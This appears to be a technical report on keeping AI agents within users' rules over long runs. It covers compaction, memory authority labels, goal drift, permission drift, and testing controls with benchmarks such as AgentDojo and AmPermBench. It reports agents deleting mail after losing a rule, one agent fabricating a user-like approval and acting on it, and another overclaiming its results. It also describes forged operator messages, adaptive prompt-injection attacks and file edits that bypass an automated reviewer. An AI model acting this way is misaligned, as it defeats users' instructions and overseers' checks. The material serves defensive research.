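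The system message is safe from summarisation only if the harness preserves it, as Microsoft's Agent Framework does. It suits rules a company knows beforehand, but a user like Yue, who thinks of a rule while typing a request, usually can't add it there.

After the deletions, Yue's agent wrote her rule into MEMORY.md, a file that OpenClaw keeps outside the conversation. Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* describes this as a safeguard because the file's contents survive compaction. Chen's result for memory entries suggests that the file helps only if the harness reloads it after each compaction, because the copy already in the conversation can be lost like any other text.

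Keeping the oldest turn of the history word for word also worked in Chen's tests. There were no violations, compared with a violation rate of 38% when the harness kept only recent messages. This method would not protect a rule that the user adds in a later turn.

Chen's own remedy, constraint pinning, covers rules from any source. The harness copies each rule into a separate list, inserts the exact wording again after every compaction and checks that the new context still contains it. With $S$ for the list of rules and $\oplus$ for joining two texts, the agent continues from

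$$\hat{H} = C(H) \oplus S$$

With pinning, none of the seven models broke a rule in the main test, and the pinned text took up only about 47 tokens. Pinning also did not make the agents overcautious. In a separate test of permitted requests, such as emailing a colleague, they completed 99% with the rule pinned and 90% with it in the ordinary history.

To find the rules, Wang, Zhang and colleagues used a small model that reads each user message as it arrives. It adds an instruction to the list if it judges that the user would still want it to apply several turns later, during an unrelated request. The list held 90% to 95% of the rules, depending on the type of history. With the list attached, agents gave the rule-abiding answer to 93% to 96% of questions, up from about 54%, which is little better than guessing because each question had only two answers.

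The list was weakest on rules about actions, such as Yue's instruction, and missed about 12% of them. It also draws only on what the user types, so company policies that reach the agent in a document have to be preserved another way. Because the procedure adds rules and skips duplicates, the builder has to provide a way to remove a rule that the user withdraws.

### Where restored rules still fail

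An agent can break a rule even when the rule is in its context. When Wang, Zhang and colleagues repeated the deletion rule in the first message after compaction, the agent still deleted mail in 13 of 100 continuations, down from 30. In one case it wrote a statement resembling the user's approval and acted on it. In another it asked for confirmation but called the deletion tool in the same turn, and eventually deleted eight emails.

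A rule's position also affects whether the agent follows it. In a test where gpt-oss-120b could call tools freely, it followed 99.7% of rules placed directly before the request, but only 73.4% when the rules were at the start of a long, uncompacted history. A larger context window is therefore not a full substitute for restoring the rules. The result also suggests that the agent may follow a restored rule less reliably as new history builds up after it, in which case the harness should repeat the rule more often than once per compaction.

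Forged authority is harder to deal with. When Chen added a recent message disguised as an operator update cancelling the pinned rules, violations rose from 0% to 17%. Labelling the rules as the operator's own, with a note that nothing in the conversation could override them, reduced violations only to 10%. As with injected instructions, the model cannot reliably verify who wrote a piece of text. Chen concludes that rule changes must arrive through a separate channel that the harness controls. Outside content in the history can also influence what a summary omits, which is another reason to store the rules before summarisation begins.

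Some rules are hard to pin because nobody stated them as rules. If a user writes that the auditor "only needs the totals this year", software that scans for instructions may miss the rule because it is phrased as a need.

Even a rule that survives intact may be useless without the facts needed to apply it. Suppose the harness restores the rule "summary totals only", but the summary no longer mentions that the assistant copied raw invoice rows into report.csv. The assistant can then send the file because nothing in its context shows that this breaks the rule. Hossain and colleagues' lineage records would prevent this if the harness kept them outside the history it compacts.

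### Rules that the harness can enforce

In the laboratory inbox, the deletion tool ran as soon as the agent called it, so the mail was protected only by the agent's memory of a one-sentence instruction. If the harness holds every deletion until the user confirms it, an agent that has lost the instruction only triggers an unexpected confirmation request. The user's confirmation has to go directly to the harness, because otherwise an invented approval, like the one in the test, could let the deletion through.

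Limits on tools, recipients and amounts also hold no matter what the summary omits. Applying a rule such as "summary totals only" still takes judgement, so the harness should keep the rule in the agent's context and show it word for word to whoever approves the email.

The harness should also handle the command to stop. Tom's Hardware reports that readers told Yue OpenClaw has such a command, which responds to the word "stop" on its own. Her messages contained other words, such as "Stop don't do anything". With a stop button, she would not have needed to know the exact wording.

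## Keeping goals and permissions stable over memory and long runs

Suppose the harness restores the invoice assistant's rule "summary totals only" after every compaction. The assistant may still send the auditor full invoices if its memory contains the line "The auditor needs the original invoices this quarter", which a supplier wrote in an email last week. The stored line doesn't show its source, so it looks like a later exception from the company.

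### How a claim gains authority in memory

Agents that keep a memory between sessions usually store short entries that a model writes from the conversation history, rather than whole conversations. Writing these entries is called consolidation. In *When Memory Becomes Authority*, Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested how consolidation affects the record of a claim's source. They call it "authority collapse" when the entry keeps the claim but loses the limits on its use.

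Their example is the entry "The user lives in Seattle". If the user said so, a later session may update the user's profile with it. If the claim came from someone else's report, the later session should ask first. After consolidation the two entries can be identical. More formally, an entry $m$ has gained authority if

$$\widehat{\Pi}(m) \nsubseteq \Pi(\ell)$$

where $\ell$ is a label for the authority of the claim's source, $\Pi(\ell)$ is the set of uses that this label permits and $\widehat{\Pi}(m)$ is the set of uses that the stored entry implies. The claim may be true and contain no instruction, so a filter for injected instructions can easily miss it.

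The researchers took 50 customer-service conversations and made seven pairs of histories from each, 350 pairs in all. In each pair, the user states a claim in one history, while in the other the same claim comes only from a source that cannot authorise its use, such as a tool result or the assistant's own suggestion. The later task is the same for both, but the agent should act on the claim only if the user made it.

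Zhan and colleagues tested seven ways of writing memories, most adapted from widely used systems, with each of seven models. At least one unauthorised claim gained authority in 48 of the 49 combinations, and the other combination stored no unauthorised claims. On average across the 49 combinations, 17.8% of the unauthorised claims gained authority, 8.2% were stored with their limits intact and 74.0% were not stored. So about two-thirds of the unauthorised claims that reached memory had gained authority.

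A low rate may therefore just mean that the system forgets a lot. When the researchers required the simplest memory writer to keep the claim, the share of claims that gained authority rose from 21.6% to 55.8%. Also instructing it to preserve the speaker and any endorsement lowered the share to 9.9%.

### What an authority label changes

In a second test, the researchers gave seven models the stored claims directly and varied what came with them. The labels marked what the user said as "authorised", the assistant's statements as "attested" and tool results as "unendorsed".

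| What the agent received | Forbidden actions taken | Permitted actions completed |
|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 50.3% | 49.4% |
| The claim, with its source in the wording | 40.5% | 53.6% |
| The claim and a general warning about memory | 26.2% | 26.1% |
| The claim and a correct label | 5.8% | 53.9% |
| The claim, its source and a correct label | 2.7% | 53.9% |

When a claim had no label or source, the agents acted on it about equally often whether or not the user had made it. The general warning made them act less often on all claims, so it didn't help them tell good claims from bad.

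A real system has to work out the labels itself. In the final test, one model picked the message that best supported each entry, and software based the label on the role of that message's author. The agent took the forbidden action in 59 of 350 cases (16.9%) without labels and in none with them. It completed 139 permitted actions without labels and 140 with them. This test used a single combination of models, and Shah and Kathrotia warn that attackers can target the labeller.

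The label's effectiveness also depends on the model that reads it. GPT-5.4 mini still took the forbidden action in 33.1% of cases when the claim came with a correct label but no source. It would be safer for the harness to check the label before a consequential call, much as FIDES checks its trust labels.

### Outdated memories

An entry from a reliable source can still become wrong. Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *TEPA*, simulated tasks in which the tool that works changes partway through. After a full reversal, a system without memory succeeded 30.9% of the time and one that only added entries succeeded 21.0% of the time. TEPA, which takes an entry out of use once newer results contradict it, reached 95.0%. If memory supplies an outdated entry with probability $\xi$, the agent follows it with probability $\eta$, and the entries that are still correct raise success by $b$, then memory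 does more harm than good when

$$\xi\eta > b$$

These simulations used simple software, not a language model, to make the choices, so they show how old entries can do harm but don't measure how much harm such entries do to a real agent.

TEPA needs two entries that clearly concern the same thing. But people often mention a change in their circumstances without saying which earlier statement no longer holds. In Chao, Bai and colleagues' *STALE* (2026), for instance, a user who cycles to work later mentions a broken leg. Across 400 such scenarios, the best model answered 55.2% of the questions correctly, and models often found the new information without acting on it. Similarly, in *When Does Memory Help?* (2026), the memory system supplied the correct latest value in 55 episodes, but the agent used it in only 30 of them.

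Agents may also fail to check whether a stored restriction still applies. In *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked*, Nakayashiki (2026) gave agents six stored entries and let them check the sources of two. One entry contained a restriction that a newer record had withdrawn. In the procurement version, the entry ruled out a cheap supplier for unreliable delivery, but two later quarters of data showed that this concern no longer applied. Agents checked the restriction about one time in five and followed it in roughly three cases out of four. When Nakayashiki used one of the two checks on the restriction, the number of decisions that matched the current record rose from 34 to 145 out of 150. In a further experiment, telling agents in one sentence to prefer checking entries that limit an option under consideration worked about as well.

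Once these agents saw the newer record, they nearly always followed it, unlike the models in *STALE*. The archive marked which record was current. This probably explains the difference, and it is a good reason to mark replaced entries explicitly. All the outdated entries were restrictions, so following them made the agents too cautious. Following an outdated permission would be more dangerous, but the experiments did not test this.

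### Goals that drift during a run

An agent's own history can make it drift from its goal. *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) tested models that managed a simulated investment fund. Their instructions set one goal, either to maximise profit or to minimise emissions, but they also received emails and news articles with arguments for the other. The drift score runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much smaller a share of the money a model invests in line with its goal under this pressure than without it.

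When instructions only stated the goal, scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for the profit goal and from 0.25 to 0.37 for the emissions goal. Telling the agent that this was its "one and only goal" reduced drift considerably, but did not prevent it when agents had to pursue the other goal first and then switch back. GPT-4o mini drifted after 16 steps on the temporary goal, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed almost no drift after 64. Agents were more likely to keep unsuitable stocks they already held than to buy new ones.

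Distance from the instructions does not seem to be the main cause of drift. When Arike and colleagues replaced the first phase with equally long filler text, drift was much lower for nearly all models. When they filled the history with meaningless replies, drift rose as the examples accumulated. This suggests that agents copy the pattern of earlier actions, though most of the correlations supporting this explanation were not statistically significant.

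Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the experiment with models from 2025. They measured drift at each step $t$ as

$$GD_t = \frac{1}{2} - \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{B_{\text{goal}} - B_{\text{other}}}{B_{\text{total}}}$$

where $B_{\text{goal}}$ is the money in stocks that suit the goal, $B_{\text{other}}$ is the money in stocks that suit the competing goal and $B_{\text{total}}$ is the whole budget. An even split gives 0.5.

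Apart from minor fluctuations, all the newer models scored zero for drift over 30 steps of pressure. The researchers then had each model take over a 30-step run in which GPT-4o mini had drifted. Over the next ten steps, Qwen3-235B and the standard Gemini 2.5 Flash generally moved further from the goal. The reasoning versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually recognised the right goal but struggled to return to it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini recovered consistently. In a harder version with a 32-step temporary goal, only GPT-5.1 recovered consistently. The other models typically invested new money correctly but did not sell the old stocks.

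Each model ran ten times, and every takeover in the first version continued the same drifting history. The results show that a model can resist pressure and still inherit drift from a history it continues, but they don't reliably measure how often this happens with today's models.

The effect was much weaker in a simulated hospital emergency room. There the agent had to place insured patients ahead of uninsured ones, while patient deaths and messages from administrators put pressure on it to sort by severity. After a takeover under pressure, only Qwen3-235B drifted notably. Menon and colleagues think this is mainly because sorting a queue is simpler than managing a portfolio, but the models may also have had a prior preference about who should be treated first. Neither result necessarily applies to invoices, so a builder has to test takeovers on the actual job.

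Editing the instructions mid-run may not help either. When the researchers replaced the profit goal in the system message with the emissions goal after 15 steps, Qwen3-235B and the standard Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing the old goal.

### Tools and permissions added during a run

Suppose a user connects the invoice assistant to a file-sharing service to download large scans from a supplier. The service also has a tool that creates public links, which gives the assistant a second way to send data out. The company's allowlist doesn't restrict these links because it covers only email recipients. *AgentRiskBOM* (2026) calls changes like this "agentic authority drift" because they alter what an agent can do while its model and code stay the same. Wider credentials, a new memory and fewer approval steps have the same effect.

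During a run, agents often find tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting them to outside services. Yan notes that no central authority verifies whether a tool's name and description fully state its effects. A coding agent can also install a package itself, which gives it all of the package's abilities.

A familiar tool can also change. *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning* (2026) describes calls that are still valid in form but that different software handles after an update or reconnection. A call that once created a private link could then create a public one.

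*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with persistent state, points out that an agent can also hold a permission long after the user's consent has lapsed, and that this usually goes undetected. Agents that start afresh for each task avoid this because their permissions reset.

Subgoals that an agent sets for itself are another source of change. *Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of an agent diagnosing a failed software release. The safe plan selects an unreviewed version, records a review and then sends live traffic to it. A revised plan skips the review, although each remaining action is permitted. The proposed system checks the new subgoal when the agent adopts it, before any traffic moves. *Runtime Authorization Consistency Checking for MCP-based Agentic Workflows* (2026) instead describes a system that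 checks each call against the permissions carried forward from earlier steps, and reports that this caught drift that simpler checks missed.

### A procedure for changes of state

The original assessment of an agent covers a particular set of tools, goals and stored information. The harness should pause consequential actions when one of the changes below occurs. In the last column, "tested" means the check or a close equivalent has been tested in experiments.

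| Change | What to check again | Basis for the check |
|---|---|---|
| The agent stores a claim from outside content | Who made the claim and which actions it may support | Tested |
| A newer record replaces the source of an entry | Whether the entry still holds | Tested |
| Another model continues the run | Whether earlier actions departed from the goal | Reasoned; experiments show the problem |
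| Someone changes the task or goal | Whether to continue from the old history | Reasoned; experiments show the problem |
| The agent gains a tool, package or service | Every way it can now send or change data | Reasoned |
| The software behind a tool changes | The tool's destination, access and effects | Reasoned; demonstrations show the problem |
| Someone widens a credential or removes an approval step | The largest loss the agent could now cause | Reasoned |

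*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) proposes automating such checks by tying the agent's credentials to a fingerprint of its prompt, model, tools and memory. Any change would cancel the credentials until someone authorised the agent again. Applied literally, this would interrupt the invoice assistant whenever it took a note. A builder could avoid this by leaving unendorsed notes out of the fingerprint, provided those notes can't authorise anything.

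The second step is to record the source, date and authority of each stored item, and any entry that replaces it. Zhan and colleagues tested the authority label. Shah and Kathrotia used their own software to test broader records on 240 simulated runs, half of which contained planted faults. With full records, they could identify the step that caused the fault in 98.3% of the faulty runs, compared with 16.7% with only a log of tool calls. Without the links from each item to its sources, the figure fell to 48.3%.

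Third, permissions should expire. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) grants extra access as a lease with a maximum length of

$$\ell_{\max}(x) = \frac{L}{w(x)}$$

where $L$ is a constant and $w(x)$ is a weight for the permission $x$. With $L$ at 60 minutes, a weight of 1 for reading allows an hour and a weight of 3 for writing allows 20 minutes. The service that issued the permission withdraws it, so expiry doesn't depend on the agent's cooperation. Minutes suit a coding session better than a monthly report. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (2026) limits the number of protected actions instead, so the invoice assistant could have permission for one email to the auditor. The case for expiry is reasoned: an agent can't misuse access it no longer has, but the right length of a lease is a matter of judgement.

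Finally, the agent should start from a clean state when the task changes. The laboratory system in *Evaluating Instrument-Centered AI Agents for Table-Top Science Experiments* (2026) normally keeps tools that users or agents add during a session, but in benchmark mode it starts a fresh server and deletes those tools before each task. In the investment experiments, models that inherited drift showed almost none when they began with an empty history. This supports a clean start only indirectly, because those experiments did not test restarting as a remedy.

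Deleting old messages may not be enough to restart an agent cleanly. Shah and Kathrotia cite an experiment in which the server running the model kept the model's internal data from an abandoned attempt. In 25 of 63 cases, the leftover data changed a protected decision, even though the deleted text was no longer in the request. Rebuilding the data fixed every case.

### A supplier's note, one week later

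On Monday the invoice assistant reads the supplier's email and stores the claim about the auditor. Under the procedure, the harness saves this record:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | The auditor needs the original invoices this quarter |
| Source | Email from a supplier, read on Monday |
| Authority | Unendorsed |
| Permitted use | Telling the user what the supplier wrote |
| Replaced by | Nothing yet |

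The following Monday, the user asks the assistant to "send the auditor what they need for the quarter". The harness starts a new session with the rule "summary totals only", the four original tools and the labelled entry. Last week's connection to the file-sharing service has expired.

If the entry contained only the claim, the assistant might treat it as the answer to what the auditor needs. The rates Zhan and colleagues measured don't carry over directly, because their agents had to get the missing value from memory, whereas this assistant also has a rule against sending invoices. If the entry also has the label, the assistant should prepare the totals and tell the user about the supplier's claim.

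The harness can't detect whether the entry influenced the choice of attachment, so it holds any email to the auditor in a session that loaded the entry. It then shows the user the rule, the attachment and the source of the claim. The label has been tested, but the hold is an addition based on reasoning. The user has to make one extra decision.

The user then calls the auditor at a number from the company's own records. If the auditor wants only totals, the user approves the email and marks the supplier's entry as rejected. If the auditor needs the originals, the user changes the rule for this quarter and grants permission for one email containing them. The harness stores the user's decision as a new entry with its own end date and marks the supplier's entry as replaced.

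## Testing the controls together and stating the remaining risk

The invoice assistant now has an allowlist of recipients, a rule that the harness restores after compaction, labels on its memory entries and a hold on emails to the auditor. Researchers measured most of these controls separately, on other agents and other jobs, so an assessor has to test the combination on the work this assistant will do.

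### Completed tasks and executed harm

The assessor needs to measure, in the same runs, both how often the auditor received correct totals and how often anyone received something the rule forbids. An assistant that refuses every request would leak no invoices, but it would also give the auditor no totals.

Both figures should come from the mailbox and the files, because an agent's report can be wrong. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) tested four coding agents with one file of rules. One agent claimed more in its final message than hidden tests of its code confirmed. Another agent tried a destructive operation seven times, and a gate between the agent and the simulated service blocked it each time. The service's log contains no such request, so an assessor would record seven attempts and no executed harm.

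Counting agents' attempts to cross a boundary shows how much a control prevented. In the same study, the gate refused requests in 5 of 90 steps. With no gate and a neutral instruction file, agents crossed a boundary in only 4 of 60 runs, so harm was rare partly because agents rarely tried. An assessor can separate the control's effect from the agents' low rate of attempts by running the same tasks with the control switched off.

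### AgentDojo as a starting point

Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentDojo*, built the benchmark from which most tests of this kind start. It has four simulated environments with their own emails, files or bank accounts. A user task is an ordinary request, such as paying the bill in a certain file. An injection task is an attacker's goal, such as sending money to the attacker's account. The benchmark puts the attacker's text where an outsider could plausibly have written it, and pairs every user task with every injection task in the same environment. For the office, Slack, travel and banking environments, in that order, this gives

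$$40 \times 6 + 21 \times 5 + 20 \times 7 + 16 \times 9 = 629$$

test cases. By June 2026 the number had grown to over 900, according to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026). After each run, ordinary code inspects the environment to see whether, for example, the money moved. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model as judge because an injection that fools the agent might also fool the judge.

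Besides the attack success rate, the benchmark reports two measures:

- benign utility, the share of user tasks that the agent completes when nobody attacks;
- utility under attack, the share of cases in which the agent completes the user's task without harmful side effects.

Testing can reveal a control that stops attacks only by keeping the agent from doing its job. In one set of tests, a detector that halted the agent whenever it suspected an injection raised so many false alarms that the agent completed far fewer tasks. A simple tool filter did better. It had the model choose its tools before reading any outside content and limited it to those, and attacks succeeded in 7.5% of cases. But in 17% of cases, the tools needed for the user's task were also enough to carry out the attack.

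AgentDojo's tasks are short, with at most about 7,000 tokens of data and 18 tool calls. That is far too little to fill a current model's context, so the benchmark can't show whether an agent loses a rule when its context is compacted. Debenedetti and colleagues also note that it doesn't cover a user who gives the agent several tasks without resetting its context. An injection from the first task could then take effect during a later one that needs more powerful tools. The benchmark measures harm by whether the attacker's goal is achieved, so it can miss cases where the agent exceeds its task without being attacked. AgentDyn, the newer benchmark whose tasks require replanning, has longer workflows, and *StepGuard* (2026) tests its guard model on both benchmarks.

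### Attackers who know the defence

Testing with a fixed set of attacks measures protection against only those attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences with adaptive attackers, who adjust each attempt to the defence. The reported attack success rates for most of these defences had been near zero, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

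On AgentDojo, the attack success rate against MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist injections, rose from 2% to 96%. The defense MELON runs the agent a second time without the user's request and treats tool calls that appear in both runs as a sign of injection. Attackers who knew nothing about MELON succeeded 76% of the time, and those who knew its design succeeded 95%.

Nasr and colleagues also held a competition with more than 500 human attackers. Automated search succeeded in 69% of a selected group of scenarios, and the human attackers together succeeded in all of them. An assessor should therefore test the controls with human attackers as well as software, and tell those attackers how the controls work.

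All 12 defences depended on how a model behaves, using special prompts, extra training, detectors or hidden test signals. None was a limit enforced by ordinary software. In the tests by Cardei and colleagues, the hand-checked allowlists held against adaptive attackers, but some of the model-written banking policies did not. When testing software limits, the assessor should therefore focus on attacking the policy and any route around it. A failed attack doesn't prove that a control is sound, because a better attacker might succeed.

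### Commissioned tests of automated reviewers

Anthropic commissioned the company Trajectory Labs to test coding agents against prompt injection in July 2026. Trajectory Labs ran 72 scenarios ten times each, with and without automated review. The table shows how often the attacks succeeded.

| Agent | No reviewer | Automated review |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 in Claude Code | 0.09% on average | 0% |
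| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 19.03% | 5.83% |

The percentages are consistent with 720 attempts per model. If so, 0.09% is two successes in 2,160 attempts, which means Claude Code's reviewer had almost no attacks to stop and the zero success rate mostly reflects the models' own resistance. In Codex, where many attacks got past the model, automated review cut the success rate by more than two-thirds but still let through about 42 attacks.

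Trajectory Labs had tuned the attacks on an older model, Claude Opus 4.7. This makes the comparison between vendors fairer, but it doesn't show how either system would do against an attacker who adapts to it. OpenAI had also released a new version of its reviewer by the time Anthropic published the results.

A few weeks later, Willison (2026) reported that the security researcher Johann Rehberger had found an attack on Claude Code's automated review with Opus 5. Rehberger claims that it works 80% of the time. Attackers need only one attack that works, and one can exist even when other attacks have failed 720 times.

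Anthropic also ran a two-week pilot with Apollo Research, a British AI safety company. Apollo inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions and told Anthropic which ones the reviewer had missed. Anthropic then strengthened the reviewer, mainly by giving it more context, such as whether a code repository is public. In a second round with attacks Anthropic had never seen, the new reviewer caught about half of the attacks the earlier version would have missed, and missed about 2% of those the earlier version would have caught.

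Across both sets of attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The combined figure includes attacks that Anthropic had used to improve the reviewer. If the miss rate on the unseen set also began at 12%, it would have fallen to

$$0.12 \times 0.5 + 0.88 \times 0.02 \approx 7.8\%$$

so most of the improvement seems to carry over to new attacks. The miss rates come from Anthropic. Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) describes the pilot without giving any, and expects to repeat such tests when a new version of a reviewer ships or the agents become riskier.

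UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, tested successive versions of an internal Anthropic reviewer and found vulnerabilities in every one. In some cases, an attacker's best strategy was to use actions that the reviewer never saw.

### Testing each control and then the whole

Software limits are the easiest controls to test separately. The assessor sends forbidden calls straight to the harness, without a model, and checks that it rejects them.

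Claude Code's reviewer is harder to isolate because Anthropic doesn't offer it as a separate program, so *Ajar* (2026) tested it inside Claude Code by instructing the agent to propose particular calls. When the researchers put the same instruction in the user's message, the reviewer allowed every call, presumably because it took the message as permission. A test of overreach must therefore keep the harmful action out of the user's request. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (2026) uses a related method, with four versions of each scenario that differ in what the user authorised.

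The reviewer's decision also depends on how the action is described. Kodathala and colleagues had 15 language models judge attacks on an approval step. The models caught 30% of the attacks when the agent described its own action and 98% when separate software described the actual call. With the software's description, they also refused 16% of harmless requests that resembled attacks, mostly because of a flaw in the test material.

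Some comparisons remove the features that change during a long run. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) starts every Claude Code run from an empty configuration, with automatic memory and connections to outside tool servers switched off. This makes the runs comparable, but the results can't cover memories or tools that the agent gains later.

A test of the whole system can reveal harm that bypasses a control. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Code independently of Anthropic, using a benchmark called AmPermBench. Its 128 requests are harmless in intent but vague in scope. One example is "cancel my stale job for ticket 4812", where similarly named jobs belong to other people and the agent must leave them alone. The agent attempted 253 actions that changed something.

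| Type of action | Unsafe actions allowed | Safe actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Sent to the reviewer | 64 of 91 (70.3%) | 22 of 69 (31.9%) |
| File edits that skip review | 51 of 51 (100%) | 0 of 42 (0%) |
| All | 115 of 142 (81.0%) | 22 of 111 (19.8%) |

Claude Code exempts edits inside the project because users can normally inspect and reverse them. In AmPermBench, some project files controlled live jobs and stored data. When the agent couldn't find the usual command for a job, it often edited the file instead. If $s$ is the share of unsafe actions that skip review and $m_r$ is the reviewer's own miss rate, the whole system misses

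$$m = s + (1-s)\,m_r = 0.359 + 0.641 \times 0.703 \approx 0.81$$

Even a perfect reviewer would have let through 36% of the unsafe actions. The agent safely completed 29.7% of tasks without permission checks and only 32.8% with the reviewer, because the reviewer also blocked legitimate work.

The 81% miss rate is compatible with the 17% that Anthropic measured on real cases of overreach, because Ji and colleagues deliberately placed permitted and forbidden targets side by side and simulated an environment in which file edits had unusual power. They ran each request once, with a single agent model, in a version from April 2026. A language model judged the actions, and a person who checked 50 of its judgements agreed with 44. The miss rate may have changed since April, but in the October 2026 setup of *Shall We Approve?*, permitted file operations inside the working folder still skip the reviewer.

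The invoice assistant has a similar gap, because copying raw invoice rows into report.csv is an ordinary file edit. An assessor who tested only the edit or only the email could miss the harm.

### What zero successes in 720 attempts can establish

If every attack attempt succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance that all $n$ attempts fail is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which this chance falls to 5%:

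$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

For $n = 720$ the bound is 0.42%. But Trajectory Labs ran each scenario ten times, and an attack that fails once may well fail on every repeat. If all ten repeats always had the same outcome, the test would contain only 72 independent results and the bound would be 4.1%. Between these extremes, the effective number of results is roughly

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (k-1)\rho}$$

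where $k$ is the number of repeats and $\rho$ is the correlation between them. A correlation of 0.5 gives about 131 results and a bound of 2.3%.

When every attempt fails, $\rho$ can't be estimated from the data, so 4.1% is the cautious figure to report. That rate would allow for about 41 successes in 1,000 similar attempts, instead of 4. *Same Operation, Different Permission* makes the same distinction, noting that its 160 test inputs are not 160 independent scenarios. Ji and colleagues allowed for dependence between actions within one request, which gave a range of 73.8% to 87.4% around their 81.0% figure.

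The calculation treats future attacks as random draws from the same kinds of scenario, so neither bound applies to an adaptive attacker, who searches for attacks that work.

### Why two reviewers can miss the same actions

Multiplying two reviewers' miss rates can underestimate how many dangerous commands both will miss. In Anthropic's study with paid testers, the automated reviewer missed 11.0% of the 1,053 dangerous commands and the testers missed 86.4%. Multiplying those rates predicts that both would miss 9.5%, or about 100 commands, but they both missed the same 110.

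The testers caught only 5.2% of the 116 commands that the automated reviewer had missed, compared with 13.6% overall, so commands that deceived the software were evidently also harder for people to recognise. The correct calculation uses the testers' miss rate on those 116 commands:

$$P(\text{both miss}) = \frac{116}{1053} \times \frac{110}{116} \approx 10.4\%$$

The error is small here because the testers missed most commands. It can be much larger for two good reviewers. If each misses 10% of harmful actions, together they miss 1% when their errors are independent and 10% when they fail on the same actions. Attackers can also look for actions that get past both reviewers. Nasr and colleagues found that adaptive attacks still worked when a system combined several detectors. The assessor should therefore collect the actions that get past the first reviewer and measure how many the second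 catches.

### A long test for the invoice assistant

A realistic test has to include the changes that occur over weeks of work. The test sequence proposed below combines failures that researchers have measured separately.

1. The user states the rule "summary totals only", and the assistant works through several hundred invoices. One contains a supplier's false claim that the auditor needs the originals.
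2. The assessor continues the run until the harness has compacted the history at least twice and the assistant has written to its memory.
3. The user connects a file-sharing service.
4. In a new session a week later, the user asks the assistant to send the auditor what they need.
5. Software checks what reached the auditor and every other outside address, and whether the totals were correct.

The assessor then repeats the sequence without the attacker, and again with each control switched off in turn. The attacker should know the allowlist, the plan and the prompt that produces the summaries, and should be able to choose the suppliers' text and amounts. If the plan has branches, letting the attacker choose these inputs also tests for branch steering. The employees who normally approve emails should answer the approval requests, because simulated approvers can't show how often real people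 refuse.

If 59 independent runs end without a leak, the 95% upper confidence bound on the leak rate is just under 5%. Getting it below 1% takes 299 leak-free runs. The runs need different invoices and attacks, since 59 repeats of one case would reveal little about others.

### Recording the remaining risk

A useful statement of risk separates what software prevents from what the tests only found to be rare. For the invoice assistant, the assessor might first state that only the auditor can receive an email, even if the model and every reviewer fail. The assessor might then report that no invoice reached the auditor in 59 varied runs, along with the resulting bound on the failure rate, the software versions, what the attackers knew and how often the correct totals arrived. Once the user connects the file-sharing service, the email limit no longer covers every way the assistant can send data,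 and the assessor has to test the new route.

The table lists the entries for each type of control. A guarantee holds only if the software works correctly and the agent cannot bypass it.

| Control | What it guarantees | What it only makes less likely | Change that voids the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool and recipient allowlist | Calls outside the list don't run | Harm through permitted calls | A new tool, recipient or credential |
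| Sandbox | Commands can't reach files or addresses outside the boundary | Data theft through a permitted address | A wider boundary or a new connection |
| Spending cap | Losses in each period stay below the cap | Large losses over many periods | A higher cap or a new way to pay |
| Plan fixed before reading | Outside content can't add a call | False values in planned calls | Replanning after the agent reads outside content |
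| Plan with branches | Outside content can't add a call | Harm through branch steering, if each branch has its own limits | A new branch, or a new model to read the screen |
| Data labels and policies | Data that the policy forbids can't reach protected calls | Harm through data that the policy permits | A new policy, tool or interpreter |
| Human approval | Only the approved action runs, if software ties the approval to it | Harmful actions that the person fails to recognise | More requests, a new approval screen or new staff |
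| Automated reviewer | Nothing | Harmful actions among those it reviews | A new reviewer, agent model or exemption from review |
| Rule restored after compaction | The exact wording is in the agent's context | Actions that break the rule | A new agent model or a change to the harness |
| Memory labels | Unendorsed entries can't authorise protected calls, if the harness enforces the labels | Actions based on an outsider's claim | A new memory writer, labeller or agent model |
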